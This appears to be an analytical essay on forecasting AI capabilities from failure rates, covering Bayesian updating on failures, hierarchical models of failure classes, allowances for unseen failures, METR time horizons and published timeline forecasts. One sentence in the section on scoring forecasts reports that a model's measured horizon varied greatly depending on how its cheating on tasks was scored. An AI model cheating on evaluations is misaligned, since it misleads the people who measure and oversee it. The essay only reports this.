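Suppose that models fail 10% of easy tasks if there is a lasting limit and 2% if reliability is patchy. A forecaster who gives the lasting limit a 20% chance has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. How far one failure should change this depends on how somebody found it:

| How the failure was found | Probability if lasting | Probability if patchy | Likelihood ratio | New belief in a lasting limit |
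|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one task chosen at random | 10% | 2% | 5 | 56% |
| By trying 200 tasks until one failed | almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 20% |

The 98% is the chance of at least one failure in 200 independent tasks (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Someone who tries that many tasks will almost certainly find a surprising failure either way, so finding one is hardly evidence. Sotala's cases are closer to the second row, because millions of people use chatbots and share their oddest mistakes.

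He could reply that his argument depends on the kind of failure, not just on its existence. o1's repeated losses to the same fork are hard to dismiss as bad luck. If each loss were independent and had a 30% probability, five in a row would happen about once in 400 tries. But the games took place in one conversation, where a record of earlier losses may make further losses more likely. Even a systematic failure can disappear in the next model, as GPT-5-thinking's success against the fork suggests. A failure that persists through several generations of models while their other abilities improve is much better evidence of a lasting limit.

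Claude's success after a hint can support either side. A model that finds the right algorithm when asked about it has some of the ability it needs, which fits the view that its reliability is patchy. But Sotala thinks the model lacks the ability to recognise, without help, what a new problem requires. A forecaster could test this by checking whether newer models need fewer hints on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

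### Whether later success counts

Sotala wrote that if future models succeeded at all his published tasks, this would provide "zero evidence" that they could reach AGI. His reason is that developers may train models on the tasks once they have read about them. The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that a model trained on a task succeeds 95% of the time under either explanation. An untrained later model succeeds 20% of the time if the limit is lasting and 70% if it is not. The forecaster starts with a 50% belief in a lasting limit:

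| Chance that developers trained on the task | Success if lasting | Success if patchy | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 0.70 | 41% |
| 0% | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 22% |

Sotala is right about the first row. He can also count the original failures as evidence while ignoring later successes, because once the tasks were published, a model could succeed by having been trained on them. If developers may not have trained on them, though, a later success is still weak evidence against him.

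A forecaster who treats failure on a new task as evidence of a lasting limit has to treat success as evidence against one. A model either succeeds or fails, so if failure is more likely under a lasting limit, success must be less likely. In the last row, failure has a probability of 80% under a lasting limit and 30% otherwise, so a failure would raise the forecaster's belief in a lasting limit from 50% to 73%, and a success would lower it to 22%.

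Sotala's broader prediction is that models will learn whatever developers train them on and continue to show puzzling weaknesses elsewhere. This is almost impossible to refute if critics may choose the next weakness after seeing the results. Testing it fairly requires defining a failure class in advance, deciding what score would count as success, and drawing new tasks from the class when a new model appears. Schepanowski and Ling's random boards are suitable for this, as are the new tic-tac-toe-style games in *TTT-Bench*, which Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025) created to test reasoning models.

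The class also has to be broad, because success on new boards of one puzzle may show only that a developer trained on that puzzle, as Bhatia's 15-puzzle model illustrates. A broader class might include several kinds of puzzle with rules that the testers invent just before the test. If models improved on those too, Sotala's second step, that learning does not carry over, would be doubtful.

In the discussion below his post, Sotala said he expected reasoning models to master sliding puzzles eventually, because a computer can generate and check endless examples, but he thought they might not improve much at anything else. Keeping track of objects in stories would be a good test of this, since a computer can't check success there as easily. A researcher could write new stories in which objects change places, ask each generation of models to continue them, and have people count the contradictions.

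He also lowered his confidence that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, from about 70% to at most 30%, after considering how a model might learn to check whether a draft contradicts anything earlier. He added that he would take AGI from current methods more seriously if generalisation again improved with model size at the rate it once did. His position is therefore much easier to test than the phrase "zero evidence" suggests.

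### Inability or unreliability

One commenter, who had studied the question for about nine months, thought Sotala's view plausible but very hard to distinguish from the alternative, because a model that cannot generalise and a model that is merely unreliable can give the same wrong answers. The commenter pointed out that successive models had lost track of a game board less often, as would be expected if reliability were improving. Critics had also repeatedly said that language models could not do some task, and the next models had done it within months. The commenter had collected the strongest challenges of this kind, and four months later models did dramatically better on them.

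Sotala answered that he was not predicting failure at any particular task. He also argued that history supported his view, because people had announced with each new model that language models finally did more than apply stored patterns, and similar failures had reappeared each time. The commenter accepted this as a fair point.

The two histories are compatible because they concern different claims. Critics have often been wrong when they named a specific task that AI systems would keep failing, while the claim that some strange failures will remain has held up well. That broader claim would be true of any system with a failure rate above zero, so its success is weak evidence about whether language models can reach AGI.

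Repeated runs give more direct evidence. The top models had a perfect family pass@4 on Humanity's First Exam, so unreliability explains their failures on short, easy questions better than a lasting limit does. But the exam hardly tests whether models can apply what they learn to a new field, which is Sotala's main concern.

One reader solved the sliding puzzle using only text and, like the models, kept forgetting where the pieces were. Unlike Claude, this reader noticed the mistakes and eventually found a valid 15-move solution. Other readers pointed out that students often fail to apply what they learned at school to unfamiliar problems, so failing to generalise cannot by itself rule out general intelligence. Sotala's argument depends on models generalising much less well than people, but his examples did not include a human comparison.

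Another reader suggested that the failures might resemble optical illusions, which training with enough feedback could correct. This reader proposed checking whether Sotala's observations still held in late 2025, or perhaps the first half of 2026. Schepanowski and Ling's results suggest that models still failed at the sliding puzzle in late 2025, at least without tools.

### Marcus and the 2026 survey

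Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, recalls in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* that he warned in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences or represent causes. He believes that scaling up language models has not solved this and that companies should invest in alternatives. He cites as evidence a survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), and discloses that Goodman once worked with him at a start-up.

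The survey classifies failures in two ways. One is by the kind of reasoning: informal (such as judging what another person believes), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (dealing with physical objects and space). The other is by the kind of failure:

- **Fundamental failures** come from a model's architecture or training and affect many tasks. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but not the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, who is his mother.
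- **Application-specific limitations** affect one area, such as predicting how people will behave.
- **Robustness issues** appear when a small change to a question, such as renaming a function in a programming task, changes the result.

These categories can overlap. They help researchers organise hundreds of studies, but calling a failure fundamental does not show that it will last. Song and colleagues report that training on reversed sentences can reduce the failure in the Tom Cruise example, although some researchers argue that making models larger would not be enough to fix it. Song and colleagues also report that GPT-3 mostly failed standard tests of whether a model understands other people's beliefs, while GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of them. Small changes to those tests still caused errors in the newer models.

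Most of the survey's evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with some results for o1 and o3-mini. Marcus therefore goes too far when he presents the survey as a verdict on the latest systems. A survey of failures also leaves out most successes, so it cannot show how often models fail. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some failures and that it includes too few tests with long conversations or several agents.

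Readers raised the same problem in a Hacker News discussion started by T-A (2026). One disputed the survey's claim that language models quickly fail at multiplication as the numbers grow, and reported that GPT-5 Pro had multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly without tools. Others objected that ChatGPT might have run code without showing it. The tester cited OpenAI's documentation, but it applied to the version for developers, and the conversations the tester had shared came from ChatGPT. They did not settle the dispute, and a few correct answers would not establish a low failure rate anyway.

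Song and colleagues recommend a permanent benchmark of failures that keeps the old difficult cases, adds new ones and tests the latest models regularly. Such a benchmark would show which failures persist if it also included fresh variants of the old cases. Without those variants, a high score on the old cases could reflect training on the published questions.

### Predictions that people scored afterwards

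In 2023, Jessica Taylor made a small-scale version of Sotala's prediction. She chose a prompt that asks for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. One answer is "the dog dog ran ran to the big big big red red red barn and then slept until dawn came". Taylor thought models might solve this exact prompt by 2025 but would probably still fail "something nearby that's easy for humans".

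In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged her prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. This is some evidence against the idea that models learn only the published task. But she had not defined "nearby", and she does not list the variants she based her verdict on. On a loose enough reading, the prediction was correct, since models in 2026 still failed some easy questions. Defining the failure class in 2023 would have settled whether the prediction was correct.

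Taylor also scored 11 of other people's predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated AI, including one that it would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another was partly correct. The only fully correct one was Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year. Marcus did well as a short-term forecaster, but a failure to solve the tasks by December 2025 does not show that language models never will.

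Both the list and the commenter's memory of so many mistaken sceptics come from biased samples, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Sceptics more often say that a model cannot do something, without giving a date. A single success can prove such a claim wrong, but without a deadline it can never be proved right.

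Selective memory adds another bias. Suppose critics make 100 claims that models will keep failing at something, and 30 turn out to be wrong within a year. If people remember 80% of the wrong claims, because they are embarrassing, but only 10% of the others, they will remember 24 wrong claims and seven of the others. They would conclude that 77% of such claims are wrong within a year, when the real figure is 30%.

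Even written predictions can be hard to score. In *A Bear Case*, an essay that Sotala drew on, Ruthenis (2025) mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though without becoming generally intelligent. This was too early, since models had still not solved a large share of the problems in October 2025. Ruthenis also predicted that GPT-5 would improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4, but did not say how to measure the improvement. A third prediction, that training on checkable problems would not generalise meaningfully to areas where answers are hard to check, bears directly on Sotala's argument. Scoring it would require a list of such areas and a threshold for meaningful generalisation.

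A reader of Taylor's list proposed a program to collect and score every factual prediction by about 100 prominent commentators. This would remove the bias that comes from relying on memory, although the sample would still exclude people who avoid making predictions. Researchers could do the same for AI failures by recording every failure class when it is first proposed, including those the next model no longer shows, and testing them all on the same schedule.

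## Putting failure rates into a capability forecast

Recording failure classes and retesting them on a schedule would give forecasters good data, but they would still have to turn the data into a probability that a future AI system can do a given job. This takes five steps:

1. Name the tasks, the reliability they need and whether anyone will check the results.
2. Estimate today's failure rate for each failure class.
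3. Model how these rates change from one generation of models to the next.
4. Allow for failure classes that nobody has found yet.
5. Score the forecast on later models.

### The tasks and the reliability they need

Forecasters have to specify a reliability level because the same trend can reach different reliability levels years apart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

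Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100%. Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), have no upper limit. Measured this way, the success rate rose from −1.21 to −0.16, or 0.15 per month. At that pace, agents would reach the following levels:

| Required success rate | Log-odds | Months after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 32 |

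Two measurements are too few for a serious forecast, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But at any constant pace, reaching 99% would take about three times as long as reaching 80%.

### Whether anyone can check the work

When a reliable checker can verify each retry, the relevant figure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in five independent tries (1 − 0.54⁵). Without a reliable checker, a company that needs five such tasks done correctly depends on pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, which is 2% (0.46⁵).

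Most checkers make mistakes, which limits what retries can achieve. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also a share b of the wrong ones, and the agent tries until the checker accepts something. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)·b)

where p is the agent's success rate on a single try. Extra tries cannot raise this share:

| Wrong answers accepted (b) | Agent succeeds 46% of the time | Agent succeeds 10% of the time |
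|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% |
| 5% | 94% | 69% |
| 20% | 81% | 36% |

Retries do little to fix systematic failures, but a checker is still useful because the company can give tasks that fail the check to a person.

Recent results fit this account. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing very large software engineering (SWE) projects when the results were easy and cheap to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

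These judgment tasks differ from software projects in other ways besides how easy they are to check, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of checking. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks that a computer can score. A forecaster should therefore expect checkable work to improve faster and to benefit more from retries.

### Estimating today's rate by class

An average failure rate can be badly wrong for a particular job. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. At these rates, the agents would succeed at 59% of the tasks in a job that was 60% monitoring and 20% each of the other two, but 38% if the job was 60% writing serving code and 20% each of the other two.

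A failure class is narrower than OpenAI's categories, which are types of work, because the failures in a class should have the same cause. For example, agents might fail to launch training runs because they misread error messages or because they wait too long before stopping a broken run. Splitting the data into such classes leaves few agent runs in each. A hierarchical model deals with this by using data from all the classes to estimate the failure rate in each one.

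### A hierarchical logistic model

The model predicts the probability p that model m succeeds on item i, which belongs to failure class c:

log(p / (1 − p)) = A(m) − D(i) + G(c, m)

A is the model's general ability, D is the item's difficulty, and G is the class effect. A negative G means the model does worse on this class than its ability would predict. Only the differences between these quantities affect the prediction, so a researcher has to choose a zero point, such as the difficulty of an average item.

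The word "hierarchical" refers to a second level of the model, which treats the class effects as draws from one distribution. If that distribution has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, and the runs on one class suggest an effect with a standard error of s, the best estimate is

G = observed effect × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose τ is 1 and a few runs give an effect of −3 with a standard error of 1. The estimate is −1.5, because some of the apparent weakness is probably bad luck. If more runs give the same effect and reduce the standard error to 0.5, the estimate moves to −2.4. When researchers have chosen the classes because models fail them, the mean effect will be below zero, and they should estimate it too.

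G has to be able to change from model to model. If it were fixed, it would only make every item in the class harder by the same amount, and the forecast could not distinguish a weakness that developers remove from one that persists. The table below shows items of difficulty zero and a rise in ability from 3 to 4:

| | Failure rate now | Failure rate for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items (G = 0) | 4.7% | 1.8% |
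| Class effect stays at −3 | 50% | 27% |
| Class effect shrinks to −1.5 | 50% | 7.6% |
| Class effect disappears | 50% | 1.8% |

### What a single ability score leaves out

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simpler model of the same kind. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They predict a model's score on a whole benchmark as

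score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ converts log-odds into a probability, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The benchmark takes the place of the item, and there is no class effect. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used average scores because many benchmarks do not publish results for individual questions.

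One number per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. The exceptions seem to depend on the type of task. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on the mathematics index but only 164 on the software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

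Even these separate indices can miss rare failures. If a class of tasks makes up 2% of a benchmark and a model fails half of them, those failures lower the score by only one percentage point. But for a company that mostly does such tasks, the same weakness would decide whether the model is usable.

The index is more useful for estimating how quickly A rises. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By their conversion, that rate is equivalent to the time horizon doubling about every four months.

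The pace of progress may also change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found in Anthropic's internal data that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Apparent accelerations can also be noise. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

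### How often failure classes disappear

The class effects need a separate forecast, and the best evidence for it is what happened to earlier classes. A forecaster wants the probability that a newly found failure class will disappear within a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers defined ten classes a year ago and seven have since disappeared.

Let q be the share of all such classes that disappear within a year. If the forecaster starts by treating every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the data give each value a weight proportional to q⁷(1 − q)³. The average of this distribution is

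(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 67%

and its middle 95% runs from about 39% to 89%. The record therefore favours disappearance but is compatible with most classes surviving.

This interval assumes that the ten classes disappear or survive independently. One advance in image processing might remove four of them at once, and the ten classes would then provide less information than ten independent ones. The 67% also applies only to a new class. The three that survived the year are probably harder to fix than average, so they are less likely to disappear next year.

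Selective memory can also distort this estimate. Suppose the full record contains 20 classes of failure, eight of which disappeared, but people remember seven of those eight and only three of the 12 that survived. A forecaster relying on memory would estimate (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 67%, while the full record gives (8 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 41%. A critic who collects only persistent failures would estimate too low.

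Counting fixes to single items as disappearances causes a similar error. If three of the seven classes disappeared only because developers trained models on the published examples, and models still fail new variants, the true count is four out of ten, and the estimate falls to 42%, with an interval of 17% to 69%. Researchers should therefore define disappearance in advance, for example as a failure rate on new variants no higher than the rate on ordinary items.

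### Classes not yet found

Suppose a company wants an agent that processes invoices with at least 99.5% accuracy a year from now. It tests today's agent on 10,000 invoices and sorts the failures by cause:

| Kind of invoice | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| With handwritten corrections | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| With instructions that contradict usual practice | 200 | 60 | 30% |

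Another 30 failures each have a cause that occurs only once. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance that the next trial will fail from a cause not seen before. Their estimate is the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the number of trials, which here is 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%.

The forecaster expects ability to rise by 1, which divides the odds of failure by about 2.7. The rate on ordinary invoices falls to 0.18%. If a failure class persists, its rate falls from 10% to 3.9% or from 30% to 13.6%, depending on the class. If it disappears, its rate matches that of ordinary invoices. Given the record of seven disappearances out of ten, the chance that both classes disappear is 8/12 × 9/13 = 46%. The second fraction is larger because the first disappearance would be further evidence that classes tend to disappear.

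| Classes that disappear | Probability | Failure rate from known causes | With 0.3% for unknown causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 46% | 0.18% | 0.48% |
| Handwriting only | 20.5% | 0.45% | 0.75% |
| Contradictory instructions only | 20.5% | 0.48% | 0.78% |
| Neither | 13% | 0.75% | 1.05% |

If the forecaster counts only known causes, the agent meets the requirement in the first three rows, so the forecaster would give it an 87% chance. With the allowance for unknown causes, the agent meets the requirement only in the first row, and the chance drops to 46%. Most of the disagreement between two forecasters could therefore come from this allowance, which neither can observe directly.

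The 0.3% allowance assumes that the next model will fail for new reasons as often as this one does. It could be too high if a better model has fewer one-off failures. But Turing and Good's rule only estimates how often new causes would appear under the conditions of the test, so the allowance could be too low if suppliers change their invoices or the new model introduces new weaknesses.

### Scoring the forecast

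When the next model appears, the forecaster should compare the predicted probabilities with the model's results on new items from every class. A common measure is the log score, the negative natural log of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, averaged over all answers. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a 99% chance of a correct answer scores 0.01 if the answer is correct and 4.6 if it is wrong, so the measure heavily penalises false confidence.

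The log score can show whether failure classes earn their place in the forecast. In the simple model that reproduced Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam, all the errors fell in ten of 136 families, where Astra failed 29% of the time. Suppose the next model has the same overall failure rate. One forecaster predicts 2.1% for every family. Another predicts 29% for the ten difficult families and 0.1% for the rest:

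| Forecast | Failures stay in the same ten families | Failures move to ten other families |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 29% in ten families, 0.1% elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The detailed forecast is clearly more accurate than the less detailed one if the weaknesses persist, but clearly less accurate if they move to other classes. A forecaster who is unsure which will happen should combine the two forecasts. The hierarchical model in effect does this when it shrinks the class effects.

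A forecast is hard to score if the test it relies on changes. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained horizons from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may test some models late or not at all. Forecasters who use these horizons should name the version of the test and the scoring rule, and say what happens to the forecast if nobody tests the best model.

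### How the AI Futures Project allows for gaps

The best-known forecasts that explicitly allow for what benchmarks leave out come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

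Their "benchmarks and gaps" method starts from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. It then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between RE-Bench and real work. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace, from Eli Lifland and from two professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch:

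| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, at 80% reliability | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or other feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to 42.5 months for Lifland and 74.6 for FutureSearch. The uncertainty is much larger than this difference. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for the gap on working without feedback runs from less than a month to almost four years. The two columns also differ most on this gap. Lifland thought an AI capable of month-long projects would already have learned to cope with vague goals, but he worried that AI systems improve on checkable tasks by trying many things and keeping what works.

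The last row is an allowance for unknown unknowns, like the 0.3% in the invoice example, though Lifland and Jurkovic set it by judgment. They later found one such unknown in the forecast's code, an error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and moved the median date by about nine months.

They fixed the required reliability at 80% and left out uncertainty about it, arguing that a forecaster could represent stricter reliability by requiring a longer time horizon. That works if failures become rarer at the same pace as horizons grow. If an agent still fails one class of short tasks, a longer horizon on other tasks does not compensate.

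Their other method extended METR's trend and accounted for the difference between METR's tasks and real work entirely by raising the required horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of six months on real work but ten years on METR's tasks, because those tasks are tidier and METR bases its task times on less expert people. That twentyfold difference is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at his median doubling time of 4.5 months.

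The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a slightly different milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, reduced the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. The change, a faster estimated trend and new data together moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. None of these dates has arrived, so we can't yet tell whether the allowances were the right size.

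### Forecasts of the 80% horizon

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

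| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. It already exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left. The experts' median forecast had implied a doubling time of about seven months. Some respondents may have answered after METR's update, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

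This is evidence that the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but it is one result from one benchmark. The eight-hour forecasts also look cautious, since a horizon of 3.1 hours would reach eight hours in less than six months if it doubled every four months. The forecasters may have expected the trend to slow or METR to have trouble measuring long horizons. The published medians do not show which, or whether any forecaster considered particular kinds of failure.

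### The 80% horizon on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argued that forecasts based on such benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do inside AI companies. He estimated the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's results for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Projections from capability indices gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

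Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Naam points out that the whole difference is more than tenfold, and he finds that it is growing.

OpenAI's figures suggest why. The agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, alongside the rise from 23% to 46% on shorter ones. Drawing METR's type of curve through the two points for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives these horizons:

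| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% values are rough because they come from extrapolating the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If they are roughly right, agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing about a fifth of quite short ones, which is what we would expect if some types of failure persisted. A change in the tasks researchers gave agents could produce the same pattern. Testing agents repeatedly on a fixed set of short tasks, and sorting their failures by cause, would distinguish these explanations.

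A forecaster who needs 80% reliability on real work should therefore not assume that the 80% horizon for that work grows as fast as the 50% horizon on a benchmark. However, OpenAI's agents are weak evidence about other kinds of work, and seven months is a short period.

### Erdil's case against extrapolation

All these methods start from what AI can do now. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that this is a mistake for forecasts of more than a few years. Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does with some competence. For tasks it cannot do at all, he recommends estimating how hard the task is from the computing power of the human brain, the available training data and the cost of feedback.

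His main evidence is a series of forecasts that went wrong. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks for which a programmer could write rules, but deep learning soon made this outdated. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and could not do. It left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images, so someone who extrapolated from it would have missed what were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

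Erdil's alternative treats the brain as proof that a learning algorithm with a certain amount of computing power can do any thinking task people can do. Developers now have about as much computing power as the brain uses, so they lack only the algorithm. He assumes that the computation needed to find one is equally likely to be any power of ten between what developers have already spent (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on how much evolution could have used. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will have covered three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives them a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to about 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true probability of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

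This calculation depends heavily on its upper limit. Replacing 10⁴⁵ with 10³⁵ raises the probability from 16–20% to 33–60%, and we can infer little from the brain about which limit is right. Erdil also chose his examples of failed extrapolation in hindsight. A fair comparison would include forecasts from first principles that failed.

Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability index from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared. They chose this date because it was the hardest for their method. The trend only slightly underestimated the best models of the following year, even though a new kind of training had produced them. An index that combines many benchmarks can therefore remain useful when the methods behind AI progress change.

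This test covered one year, while Erdil is mainly concerned with longer periods. Extrapolation can also fail quickly on a narrower measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns the length of tasks that models can do without writing a chain of thought (CoT). The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They roughly estimate that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

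Both sides can be right if forecasters separate tasks by whether AI ever succeeds at them. If a model fails on 10% of invoices with handwriting, a forecaster can track that rate. If every model fails every run, the log-odds have no finite estimate, and forecasters have no trend to extend. Ho and colleagues met the same problem with benchmarks on which nearly all models score close to zero. They think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. For tasks that no model ever completes, a forecaster needs arguments like Erdil's and should give a wide range of dates.

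### Whether failure terms have improved any forecast

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether adding explicit failure terms improves capability forecasts. Such a test would need two forecasts that use the same data and differ only in those terms, both scored against the performance of later models. The AI Futures Project's methods differ from one another in many other ways, and the milestones they forecast have not been reached yet. The Forecasting Research Institute scored overall predictions, so its results can't be used to isolate the role of failure rates.

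The nearest evidence comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who gave each of METR's 228 tasks its own difficulty instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Their horizon estimates did better than METR's under cross-validation, which tests predictions on data held back from the fit. More detail about the tasks therefore improved the predictions, but Nguyen and Fithian did not include failure classes, and predicting held-back results from an existing dataset is easier than predicting how future models will perform.

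Researchers could run a better test with data they already have. They could fit the hierarchical model to results from AI systems released before 2026, once with class effects and once without, and use each version to predict how systems released in 2026 did on the same items. They would have to define the classes without looking at the 2026 results and give both versions the same forecast of general ability. If class effects did not improve the log score, forecasters could drop them and use the simpler trend.
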